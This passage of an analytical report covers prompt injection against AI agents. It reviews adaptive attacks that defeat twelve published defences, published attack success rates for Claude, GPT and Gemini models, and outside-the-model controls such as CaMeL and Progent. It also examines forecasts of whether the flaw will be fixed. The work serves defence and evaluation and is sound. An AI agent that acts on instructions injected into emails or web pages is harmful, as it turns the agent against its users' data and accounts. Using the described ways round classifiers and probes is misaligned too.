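| Replacement of old systems | Fast, but new models process text in the same basic way | Spectre |
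| Incentives | AI companies want customers to trust their agents, but users bear much of the damage | SQL injection in commercial software |

Control of the default is the most encouraging factor. If someone found a reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a model, a handful of companies could deliver it to most users within a few model releases. Without such a method, replacing models quickly would not help, just as new processors did not end Spectre, though they did end Meltdown.

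The lack of an exact rule matters more, because every near-complete fix in the historical cases had such a rule. Software can check that a payment goes to an approved account, or that a particular sentence came from a web page. But nobody can yet write a rule for how much that sentence should affect an agent whose job is to use the page. Inside the model, prompt injection is therefore closer to adversarial examples than to SQL injection. An agent's actions are easier to control. Similarly, Microsoft never found a way to recognise every malicious macro, but it could still block macros in files from the internet.

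## How well do defences against prompt injection work now?

The best language models now resist nearly all the injections written to fool earlier models, but they do far worse against an attacker who has practised on the same task. Software outside the model can block a harmful action even after an injection has fooled the model, but few researchers have tested that software with attacks tailored to its design.

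### Twelve defences, attacked again

The easiest way to test a defence is with a static benchmark, a list of attacks that is fixed in advance and the same for every defence. But a real attacker whose first message fails can write a different one, and a static score is weak evidence of whether the second message would work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks tailored to each one's design. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection.

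In three of the team's four methods, a program proposed an attack and used the result to improve the next one. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the team chose the method that looked most likely to work. It also allowed itself a lot of computing power, because it wanted to know whether attackers could break a defence at all, not how much computing power they would need.

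| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% with static attacks) |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% with static attacks) |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
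| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Because the attackers could keep trying, a 95% success rate means that they eventually succeeded in nearly every test case, not that 95 out of 100 messages worked. On a subset of the tests that the human contestants and the automated search both attempted, the contestants together succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%.

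Other researchers have reported similar results for some of these defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which adaptive attacks on StruQ succeeded almost every time on one benchmark and in 80–100% of cases on another. Attacks on SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign, succeeded somewhat less often, in 88% and 46% of cases.

A model trained on known attacks learns to resist those attacks, and attackers then look for different ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with adversarial training for image classifiers, which helped only when the training kept including new attacks.

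Static benchmarks also test fewer types of attack than they appear to. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public collections into a set of 444,498 distinct attacks and classified thousands of them by how they work. Widely used benchmarks for agents covered only some of the types, and contestants who could adapt to a defence tended to choose the types that the benchmarks under-represented. Even so, only about 2% of the distinct submissions in two large contests achieved their goal, which means that a defence can stop the great majority of attempts and still be breached.

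The twelve defences may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. In some tests, the attackers also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which would often be hidden from a real attacker. And the team used each defence's own test, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than its rivals. But the study does show that a low attack success rate on a static test doesn't mean a defence is secure against a determined attacker.

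### Published rates for Claude models

AI developers now publish attack success rates for their own models, usually in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic gives the most detail, so we know most about its Claude models.

In November 2025 Gray Swan, which runs contests in attacking AI systems, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, the benchmark consists of contest attacks that had proved effective against several models, so the test is static but its attacks are unusually strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Competing models from Google and OpenAI had rates as high as 92%.

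Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute those three figures to Shade, a different Gray Swan product that automatically attacks models and refines its attacks as it goes. Anthropic reported much lower rates for Opus 4.5 in Shade's coding test, 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. Both sets of figures are for the same model in the same month, so "Opus 4.5 has an attack success rate of 10%" can't be interpreted without knowing the test and the number of attempts.

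The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If this test used 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's later tests of this kind have, those two rates would correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios, and each scenario would account for about seven percentage points.

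Three months earlier, Opus 4.5 had scored 0% in Anthropic's computer-use test with extended reasoning switched on. The newer model may have been worse, but another likely explanation is that it faced stronger attacks, since Anthropic announced after the 0% result that it would develop them for that test.

Anthropic had stopped using ART by the time of Claude Opus 5, later in 2026, because Claude models were scoring so close to perfect on it. Its system card for Opus 5 reports results on a newer Gray Swan test, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (IPI), which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

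Gray Swan then enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's rate after fifteen attempts was 4.8% on this version, more than twice its rate on the earlier one. The model was the same, but Gray Swan now tested it with some of Anthropic's ordinary safety filters switched on.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports the lowest attack success rates so far on the enlarged benchmark: 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. Nearly all the risk was in computer use, where attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. Gray Swan recorded only five successes in 7,124 runs, so the true rate for one attempt could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%, even if every run was independent.

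### What repeated attempts add

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For Opus 4.5 on ART, $p$ is 0.047, and the formula predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The observed rates were lower, especially after a hundred attempts. Other tests show the same pattern.

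| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Shade coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI (28 scenarios) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, IPI (28 scenarios) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

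The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt worked 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never worked in the other 37%, the average success rate would be 4.7% for a single attempt, 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. These rates almost exactly match what Gray Swan observed for Opus 4.5.

Other mixtures would fit three numbers about as well, so this one is illustrative rather than measured. Attempts may also depend on one another because the attacks are similar. If one message fails against a model, a close variant will probably fail too.

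Either way, a target that has withstood fifty attempts is probably one of the difficult ones. This is somewhat good for defenders, because persistence alone doesn't guarantee success. But some agents are more vulnerable than the average suggests. In the imaginary mixture, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding against an agent in the vulnerable 63% within only nine attempts. The other 37% are safe only from the attacks on the list, and a new kind of attack could work on them at the first attempt.

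### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

Anthropic's tests with Shade show how much a score depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions, with and without "probes" that check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

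| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier attacker, attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker, attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker against probes, attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker against probes, scenarios beaten at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
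| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of the earlier attacker's attempts but only 9% of the stronger attacker's, on the same 40 tasks. It looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. The probes considerably reduced the share of attempts that succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through at least once in nearly every scenario.

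Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly what the target agent is doing and risks discovery with each failure. That is a fair objection to reading 90.93% as a forecast of real attacks, but it is weaker where thousands of people use the same coding agent for similar jobs, since an attacker can buy access to that agent and practise in private.

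The figures for Fable 5.1 describe the product customers get, which combines two models. A filter sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. This is encouraging, but those requests were probably easier than average, because the filter had already removed the ones that looked most dangerous.

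Results for browsing look much better. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 web scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded. The test used Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, which combine the probes with a second classifier that can block dangerous actions. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Fable 5.1 later also had a 0% attack success rate, in 110 scenarios.

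These results don't show that the problem is solved. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%. More importantly, the attacks in the Fable 5.1 test were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had designed them to get past auto mode. One of them still did when Anthropic tested Fable 5. Both layers of auto mode are also trained classifiers, the kind of defence that Nasr's team defeated when it could adapt its attacks.

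### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the model's three versions. Indirect injections succeeded far more often, in 3.77% of attempts against Sol. Against the other two versions, Terra and Luna, they succeeded in 3.32% and 2.94% of attempts.

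Gray Swan ranked the same three versions in the opposite order. On the smaller IPI benchmark, Anthropic reports that fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Both tests measured indirect injection, but a customer looking for the safest version would choose a different one depending on which test they used. The differences in OpenAI's test are small and might partly be chance.

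The most recent comparable figure for a Google model comes from Anthropic's September card. Attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time on the enlarged IPI benchmark. That was the best result for any model outside Anthropic, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic helped to build the benchmark and published the comparison. Gray Swan also tested competitors' models through their public services, whose safeguards are not always known.

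These figures are all a few months old. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Deciding outside the model

The defences described so far all try to keep the model from being fooled. Others assume that it will sometimes be fooled, and use ordinary software outside the model to decide which actions it may take. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the most thorough of the well-known examples. Five of its designers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

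Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice in their email and send the total to their flatmate Priya. An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do next, so text in the email could change its plan. CaMeL divides the work differently.

A first model sees only the user's request, never the email. It writes a short program for the whole job, roughly like this:

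```
email  = find_latest_email(from = "plumber")
total  = read_number(email, "invoice total")
send_message(to = "Priya", text = total)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the email to another model, which has no tools and can return only a number. An instruction in the email to forward the user's whole inbox might fool this second model, but the model cannot forward anything, and the program has no step that does so.

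The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before any step that has consequences, it checks those labels against a set of rules. These checks matter when untrusted text supplies a detail of the action. For instance, if the program took the recipient's address from the email, an attacker could supply a false one. A rule could make the interpreter ask the user before sending anything to an address from that source.

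CaMeL resembles a parameterised query, because the commands are complete before the untrusted text arrives. Damianakis and Psounis point out that designs like this leave the models inside them as easy to fool as before, but CaMeL limits what a fooled model can do.

CaMeL's guarantee has limits. The plumber can still state a false total, and Priya will receive it. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program sends a message only when a private email mentions a certain name, anyone who sees whether the message goes out learns something about the email, even though no text was copied. CaMeL's designers demonstrated similar leaks. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if these require the user's approval too often, the user may start approving everything without looking.

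CaMeL also makes agents somewhat less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. Among injections of the type CaMeL was designed to stop, none succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as much input and output text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

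That much protection is worth losing one task in twelve. CaMeL suits jobs whose steps are clear from the request. In open-ended work, such as dealing with the landlord's email, the first model can't write the whole program in advance, so the loss is probably larger than the average.

### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for whether it is confidential, and anything the agent derives from the data inherits those labels. Once the agent has read untrusted text, FIDES blocks it from taking actions that require trusted input. A single untrusted email would be enough to block those actions, so FIDES can instead store the text outside the planning model's context and let the model refer to it by name.

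Such a system depends on accurate labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a security hole. Users can also create one by pasting in text from a malicious web page, because most of these systems trust whatever the user enters.

Progent is a simpler defence that checks each action the agent attempts against a list of rules, such as "send money only to these accounts", and blocks whatever the rules don't allow. Developers can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding it, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require a new design. In its designers' tests, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark.

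Progent's rules are a possible weak point. A language model can write them from the user's request and revise them during the task, and an attacker might be able to influence the revisions. The rules can also be too loose. If they allow the agent to email anyone, Progent won't stop it from emailing an attacker.

These results came almost entirely from static benchmarks, which had also made the twelve other defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent in 2026, using AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaging the results of three runs. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack, written by hand to target Progent, succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

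The adaptive attack that Narisetty's team tried did worse than the standard ones, probably because it was weak. The team used a single template on one small model, without the automated search that broke most of the twelve defences. They say the result is consistent with defences outside the model being harder to defeat, but doesn't establish that they are.

These defences should still hold up better than detectors, which an attacker can try to evade with a practically endless supply of different wordings. To get past Progent, the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, and strict rules may not permit any. Testing should therefore focus on the rules, the labels and any model that helps to write them, because an attacker's wording doesn't change how the software applies them.

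### Which improvements are established

Comparisons that use the same test, the same attacks and the same number of attempts for both models show that Anthropic's models have become much better at resisting a given set of attacks. In Shade's coding test in November 2025, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 70.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.0% of the time against Opus 4.5. On the smaller IPI benchmark, the success rate after fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On the enlarged version, it fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

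Improvement has not been steady, and more capable models are not always safer. In the Opus 5 card's browser test, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model.

Figures from different cards don't belong on a single curve. Opus 4.5's rate of 63.0% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% come from different attacks, and the first test allowed a hundred attempts while the second allowed fifteen. Even small changes to a test can matter, as when Opus 5's rate doubled on the enlarged benchmark. Gray Swan also discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used the models' reasoning mode, and Anthropic corrected the figures in September.

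Nobody has shown a comparable improvement against the best attacks available at the time. The stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, with or without probes. Fable 5.1 did better against it than Fable 5, but largely because an older model answered most of the requests. Without probes, attackers still succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

The results for defences outside the model each cover a different system, so it is too early to identify a trend. CaMeL has the strongest security argument, because one can explain why an injected command never becomes a step in the program. Progent has the only independent adaptive test described here, and that test was small.

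## What does the record imply for forecasts about prompt injection?

A forecast that prompt injection will be "solved by 2030" can't be scored, because people could agree on all the facts in 2030 and still disagree about whether it came true. Suppose by then ordinary software blocks most agents' dangerous actions and thefts are rare, but a determined attacker can still fool any model. A bank might call that solved, while a researcher who studies attacks on models probably would not.

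People who bet on such questions have already had trouble deciding what counts as a solution. Manifold's play-money market *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* had to be settled at the end of 2024. The person settling it wrote that a real solution should produce fairly broad agreement, and that the result shouldn't depend on finding three particular people who happened to believe in one.

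In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) recommends making predictions that events can refute and giving each a probability. The claim that AI will never beat a person at Go qualifies because a single game could refute it, unlike the claim that AI will never reason, which nobody can refute.

### Four questions that can be settled

"Will prompt injection be solved?" contains at least four questions of this kind. The thresholds below are debatable, but forecasters have to set some threshold in advance.

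| Question | Deadline | What would count as yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does any model come with a guarantee? | End of 2030 | A verified proof that text labelled as data can never trigger an unauthorised action by a model on general sale, which completes at least 90% as many ordinary tasks as the best models |
| Do agents withstand adaptive attacks? | End of 2028 | Independent attackers who know the defence make 200 attempts at each of 300 varied scenarios and succeed in fewer than 5% of the scenarios |
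| Are outside-the-model controls the default? | End of 2028 | At least three of the five most widely used agents come with ordinary software that blocks a published list of dangerous actions unless the user approves them |
| Have real incidents declined? | End of 2030 | Confirmed incidents per million agent users in 2029 are less than half the 2027 figure, under the same definition |

**The guarantee** has to cover every possible injected text, so failed attacks can't establish it, however many there are. The condition about ordinary tasks is needed because a model that ignored every document would meet the guarantee but be nearly useless. Pant and colleagues' proof implies that a yes answer would require a model built differently from today's.

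**The adaptive test** is one that defenses clearly fail today, since Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in nearly all of its 40 coding scenarios. But showing that a defense passes would take many more scenarios. Even if the attacker had failed in all 40, its true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 7%.

**Default controls** are mainly a question of adoption. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes deterministic controls as established practice that companies deploying agents can already use. Testers could check a product by replacing its model with a simple script that attempts every action on the list. If the software blocks them all, the protection doesn't depend on how easily the real model is fooled.

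The list of actions has to be specific. According to Poireault, Ariel Fogel of OWASP told a conference in June 2026 that in some attacks a list of permitted commands had helped the attacker, because it already included the commands the attack needed. Such a list would count as a success if the question were only whether products have "controls".

**Incidents** are the hardest to count. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications but twelfth in the public incident record, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). Criminals may rarely use it, or victims may miss it or record the theft under another name. These explanations have very different implications, and the two rankings aren't enough to tell which are true.

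Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* has a useful definition of an incident. It counted a cybersecurity incident only if AI was confirmed as the direct cause, and it excluded flaws fixed before they did any damage. The count also has to be relative to use. If the number of users grows tenfold while incidents triple, the risk per user falls by 70%.

The answers to the four questions could easily differ. OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, which is a pessimistic forecast about the guarantee. The answers to the other three questions could still be yes, and OpenAI does expect to reduce the real-world risk substantially.

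### Existing forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a forecast about prompt injection that combines a precise question, a probability and more than a handful of forecasters. The closest is another play-money market, Manifold's *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* and prompt injection, which uses a question from Carlini. (An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, and SOTA means state of the art.)

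| Deadline | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 51% |
| 1 January 2028 | 57% |
| 1 January 2029 | 76% |
| 1 January 2030 | 83% |

These prices are undated but probably come from before January 2026, and apparently only seven people had traded. They also imply a 29% chance that the first such system arrives during 2026 but only a 6% chance that it arrives during 2027, and it is hard to think of a reason for that drop.

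For a yes, Carlini requires that the model has been available for a while without any research paper showing how to break it, and that people generally agree it is hard to break. The model doesn't have to be perfect. Carlini gave Linux and Chrome as examples of software that reliably withstands attacks, though after OpenAI's 2026 search of the Linux kernel, even Linux looks less secure than it did.

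*ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) reports an informal survey of 22 machine-learning researchers, at or around a conference, about what the worst outcome of prompt injection would be in 2025. About half named malicious code written by a coding agent, and about half named stolen data; some named both. Five expected little harm, including Yiming Zhang, who guessed that damages would stay below $10 million because people wouldn't give agents enough access, and Javier Rando, who thought that criminals had easier and more profitable methods.

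Only one person mentioned defences. Jagielski took this as an unspoken prediction that nobody would solve the problem that year, but noted that the question's wording may have caused it. The worst outcome will usually involve a badly defended system, so someone could give the same answer while believing that a perfect defence existed somewhere.

Forecasts about AI and cybercrime in general are not a good substitute for forecasts about prompt injection. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* had a deadline of 30 September 2024. Its 32 forecasters gave a combined probability of 35%, and the answer was no. One result is little evidence of their skill. An attack in which criminals merely used a chatbot to write their software would also have counted.

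### Starting from past cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team on a school textbook about decision-making. The team guessed it would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

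The team had taken what Kahneman later called the inside view, which starts from the details of the project. The outside view starts from what happened to comparable projects, the reference class. In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a way to combine them. The forecaster finds the average outcome $m$ for the reference class, makes an intuitive estimate $x$ for the case at hand, and moves it towards the average:

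$$\text{forecast} = m + c\,(x - m).$$

The number $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how well such intuitive estimates have predicted outcomes in the past. If books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and $c$ is 0.6, the forecast is 8,800.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for planners. British transport guidance from 2004 based the amount to add to a new project's budget on the record of 46 railway projects. Planners had to add 40% if they would accept an even chance of overspending, and 57% if they would accept only a one-in-five chance.

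The ten flaws in the cross-case table can serve as a reference class for prompt injection, though a much worse one than Flyvbjerg's. What follows illustrates the method and isn't a forecast to plan around.

The question is whether prompt injection will have a near-complete fix by the end of 2030, eight years after it was named. As in the table, containment that stops most attacks counts as a near-complete fix. Prompt injection has already gone four years without one, so it should be compared with flaws that had also gone that long. That excludes SQL injection, cross-site scripting and Meltdown. Of the remaining seven flaws, only telephone control tones had a near-complete fix within eight years.

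One success in seven is 14%, but raw frequencies from tiny samples are unreliable, and a class with no successes would give an absurd 0%. A standard correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the estimate is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{1+1}{7+2} \approx 22\%.$$

The corresponding 95% range is 3% to 53%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes a random sample, but these cases are hand-picked famous flaws.

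The estimate depends heavily on which past flaw a forecaster considers most similar to prompt injection. A forecaster might think one flaw is so similar that it deserves as much additional weight as all seven cases together.

| Assumption | Successes and cases | Estimate for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven cases, equal weight | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Same, with the telephone case dated from the early 1960s | 0 of 7 | 11% |
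| Adversarial examples are the closest case | 1 of 14 | 13% |
| SQL injection is the closest case | 8 of 14 | 56% |

The second row shows how much these estimates can depend on the chosen start date. People were already building blue boxes in the 1960s, and counting from then instead of from Rosenbaum's 1971 article halves the estimate.

Adversarial examples are a closer match than SQL injection for what happens inside the model, so 13% is more defensible than 56% for defences that depend on the model. SQL injection had a published remedy from the start, so a forecaster who treats it as the closest case has to argue that a remedy for prompt injection already exists and developers haven't adopted it. That argument is reasonable for CaMeL when a task's steps are clear in advance, but not when an agent must read an email to find out what to do.

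A guarantee for the model itself is stricter than a near-complete fix, so its probability should be lower than these estimates. A later deadline would raise the estimates. If the deadline were the end of 2035, thirteen years after the start, Rowhammer would also count as a success, and so would Spectre if somebody fixed it by 2031. Laplace's rule would then give 33% without a Spectre fix and 44% with one.

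### Reasons to expect something faster

The main reason for a forecast to depart from the historical record is that AI now does some of the research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

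Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close, including the one for FrontierMath. The large exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that forecasters who expected little effect on economic output and employment by now were right.

These forecasts are about what AI can do, and both attackers and defenders use AI in prompt injection. If anything, the Cybench result suggests that attackers' tools improved faster than expected. So the fact that forecasters have underestimated AI isn't necessarily a reason to expect better security.

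AI should help most with the guarantee, because recent models are very good at proofs and a correct proof would let one side win outright. But somebody first has to design a useful model with a provable boundary and state exactly what that boundary should prevent. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in the first tests. Designing such a model is more like open-ended research than proving a theorem already stated.

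Fixes for prompt injection can reach users faster than fixes for most past flaws did. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections in 2025, the company retrained the model behind its Atlas browser agent and delivered it to every user. Atlas users did not have to install a patch themselves, which the owners of the machines that Slammer infected had failed to do. Central delivery helps with any improvement that a few large companies can build into their models, including a complete fix if one appears.

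### Reasons to expect something slower

The same automated attacker shows why defenders may have to keep improving their defenses. OpenAI trained a language model by trial and error to write injections, and let it test each one against a simulation of the target before choosing its final attempt. OpenAI notes that such an attacker improves whenever the underlying models do. The company has one advantage over outsiders because its attacker can read the target's private reasoning.

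That advantage is hard to measure, and outsiders also have capable models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A criminal can train an open-weight model as an attacker without any company noticing.

Adoption is the other source of delay. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. If organisations were equally slow to give agents access to money and private files, the delay would limit the damage from prompt injection. But Fogel says that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them, which would mean that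 the risk is spreading faster than the controls.

This matters most for the question about incidents, since thousands of companies build their own agents and decide what those agents can access. It matters less for default controls in the five leading products, since a few vendors could change those controls in a single release.

Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives some sense of how far all this should move the starting estimate. Suppose a specialist who has considered AI-assisted research puts the chance of a near-complete fix by 2030 at 60%. Nobody has a track record on this question, so $c$ should be low, perhaps 0.3. The forecast is then

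$$22\% + 0.3 \times (60\% - 22\%) \approx 33\%.$$

A specialist who started at 5%, thinking that attackers gain as much from AI as defenders do, would end at about 17%. Both numbers are illustrative, but they show that two people who strongly disagree about the details can reach fairly similar forecasts if they take the historical cases seriously.

### Why a falling rate may never reach zero

Published attack success rates have fallen quickly. On Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark, the rate after fifteen attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Assuming the same percentage reduction for the next model gives a rate of about 0.15%, though a rate that falls this way never reaches zero. This assumption is more sensible than extending a straight line through the two points, which gives an impossible −4.5%.

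The rate might also stop falling at some level above zero, called a floor. This could happen if some attacks exploit an ability that the agent needs for its job, as a false but plausible approval does. If $f$ is the floor and each new model removes a fixed share of the remaining risk above it, the rate after $t$ models is

$$r(t) = f + (r_0 - f)\,e^{-kt}.$$

The early part of this curve looks almost the same with or without a floor. In the made-up example below, the curve starts at 20%, and each model removes 70% of what is above the floor.

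| New models since the start | No floor | Floor of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.54% | 1.03% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.66% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.55% |

After three models, the expected number of successes in a test with 1,000 attempts is about five if the success rate has no floor and ten if it has one, a difference that chance could easily hide. After five models, the expected counts are 0.5 and 5.5, and the difference starts to become detectable. Forecasters would therefore learn whether there is a floor only after several more releases, and only if the test stayed the same.

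Tests don't last long, because developers replace them when models score too well, as Anthropic did with ART. Each test can therefore show an attack success rate falling towards zero while the best available attacks keep working. The *International AI Safety Report* found in November 2025 that success rates had been declining, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

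Testers could get better evidence of a floor by giving each new model to attackers who can train against it, with the same budget each time. If the attackers' success rate levelled off over several models, and the remaining successes were mostly of one type, that type would probably need a different remedy. If the rate kept falling by a similar percentage with each model, that would be evidence against a floor, at least down to the lowest rate the test could measure.

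A count of zero successful attacks is also hard to interpret. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded (Willison 2026). The result surprised Willison, and it is good evidence that casual attacks on a well-instructed assistant now mostly fail.

Even if the attempts were independent, though, the true success rate could be as high as 0.05%. If one message in 10,000 worked, there would be a better than even chance of 6,000 messages producing no successes, and a criminal who sent a million could expect about a hundred. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which did far worse against persistent attackers in Anthropic's computer-use tests.

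## What should be deployed while the flaw remains?

It is reasonable to deploy an agent that reads untrusted text if an attacker who controlled it could do only limited damage, which somebody would notice and could undo. Few organisations should yet let an agent read strangers' messages, hold confidential data and act on its own all at once. Known losses from prompt injection are small so far, but the record is too short and patchy to justify giving agents more freedom.

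### Harm so far

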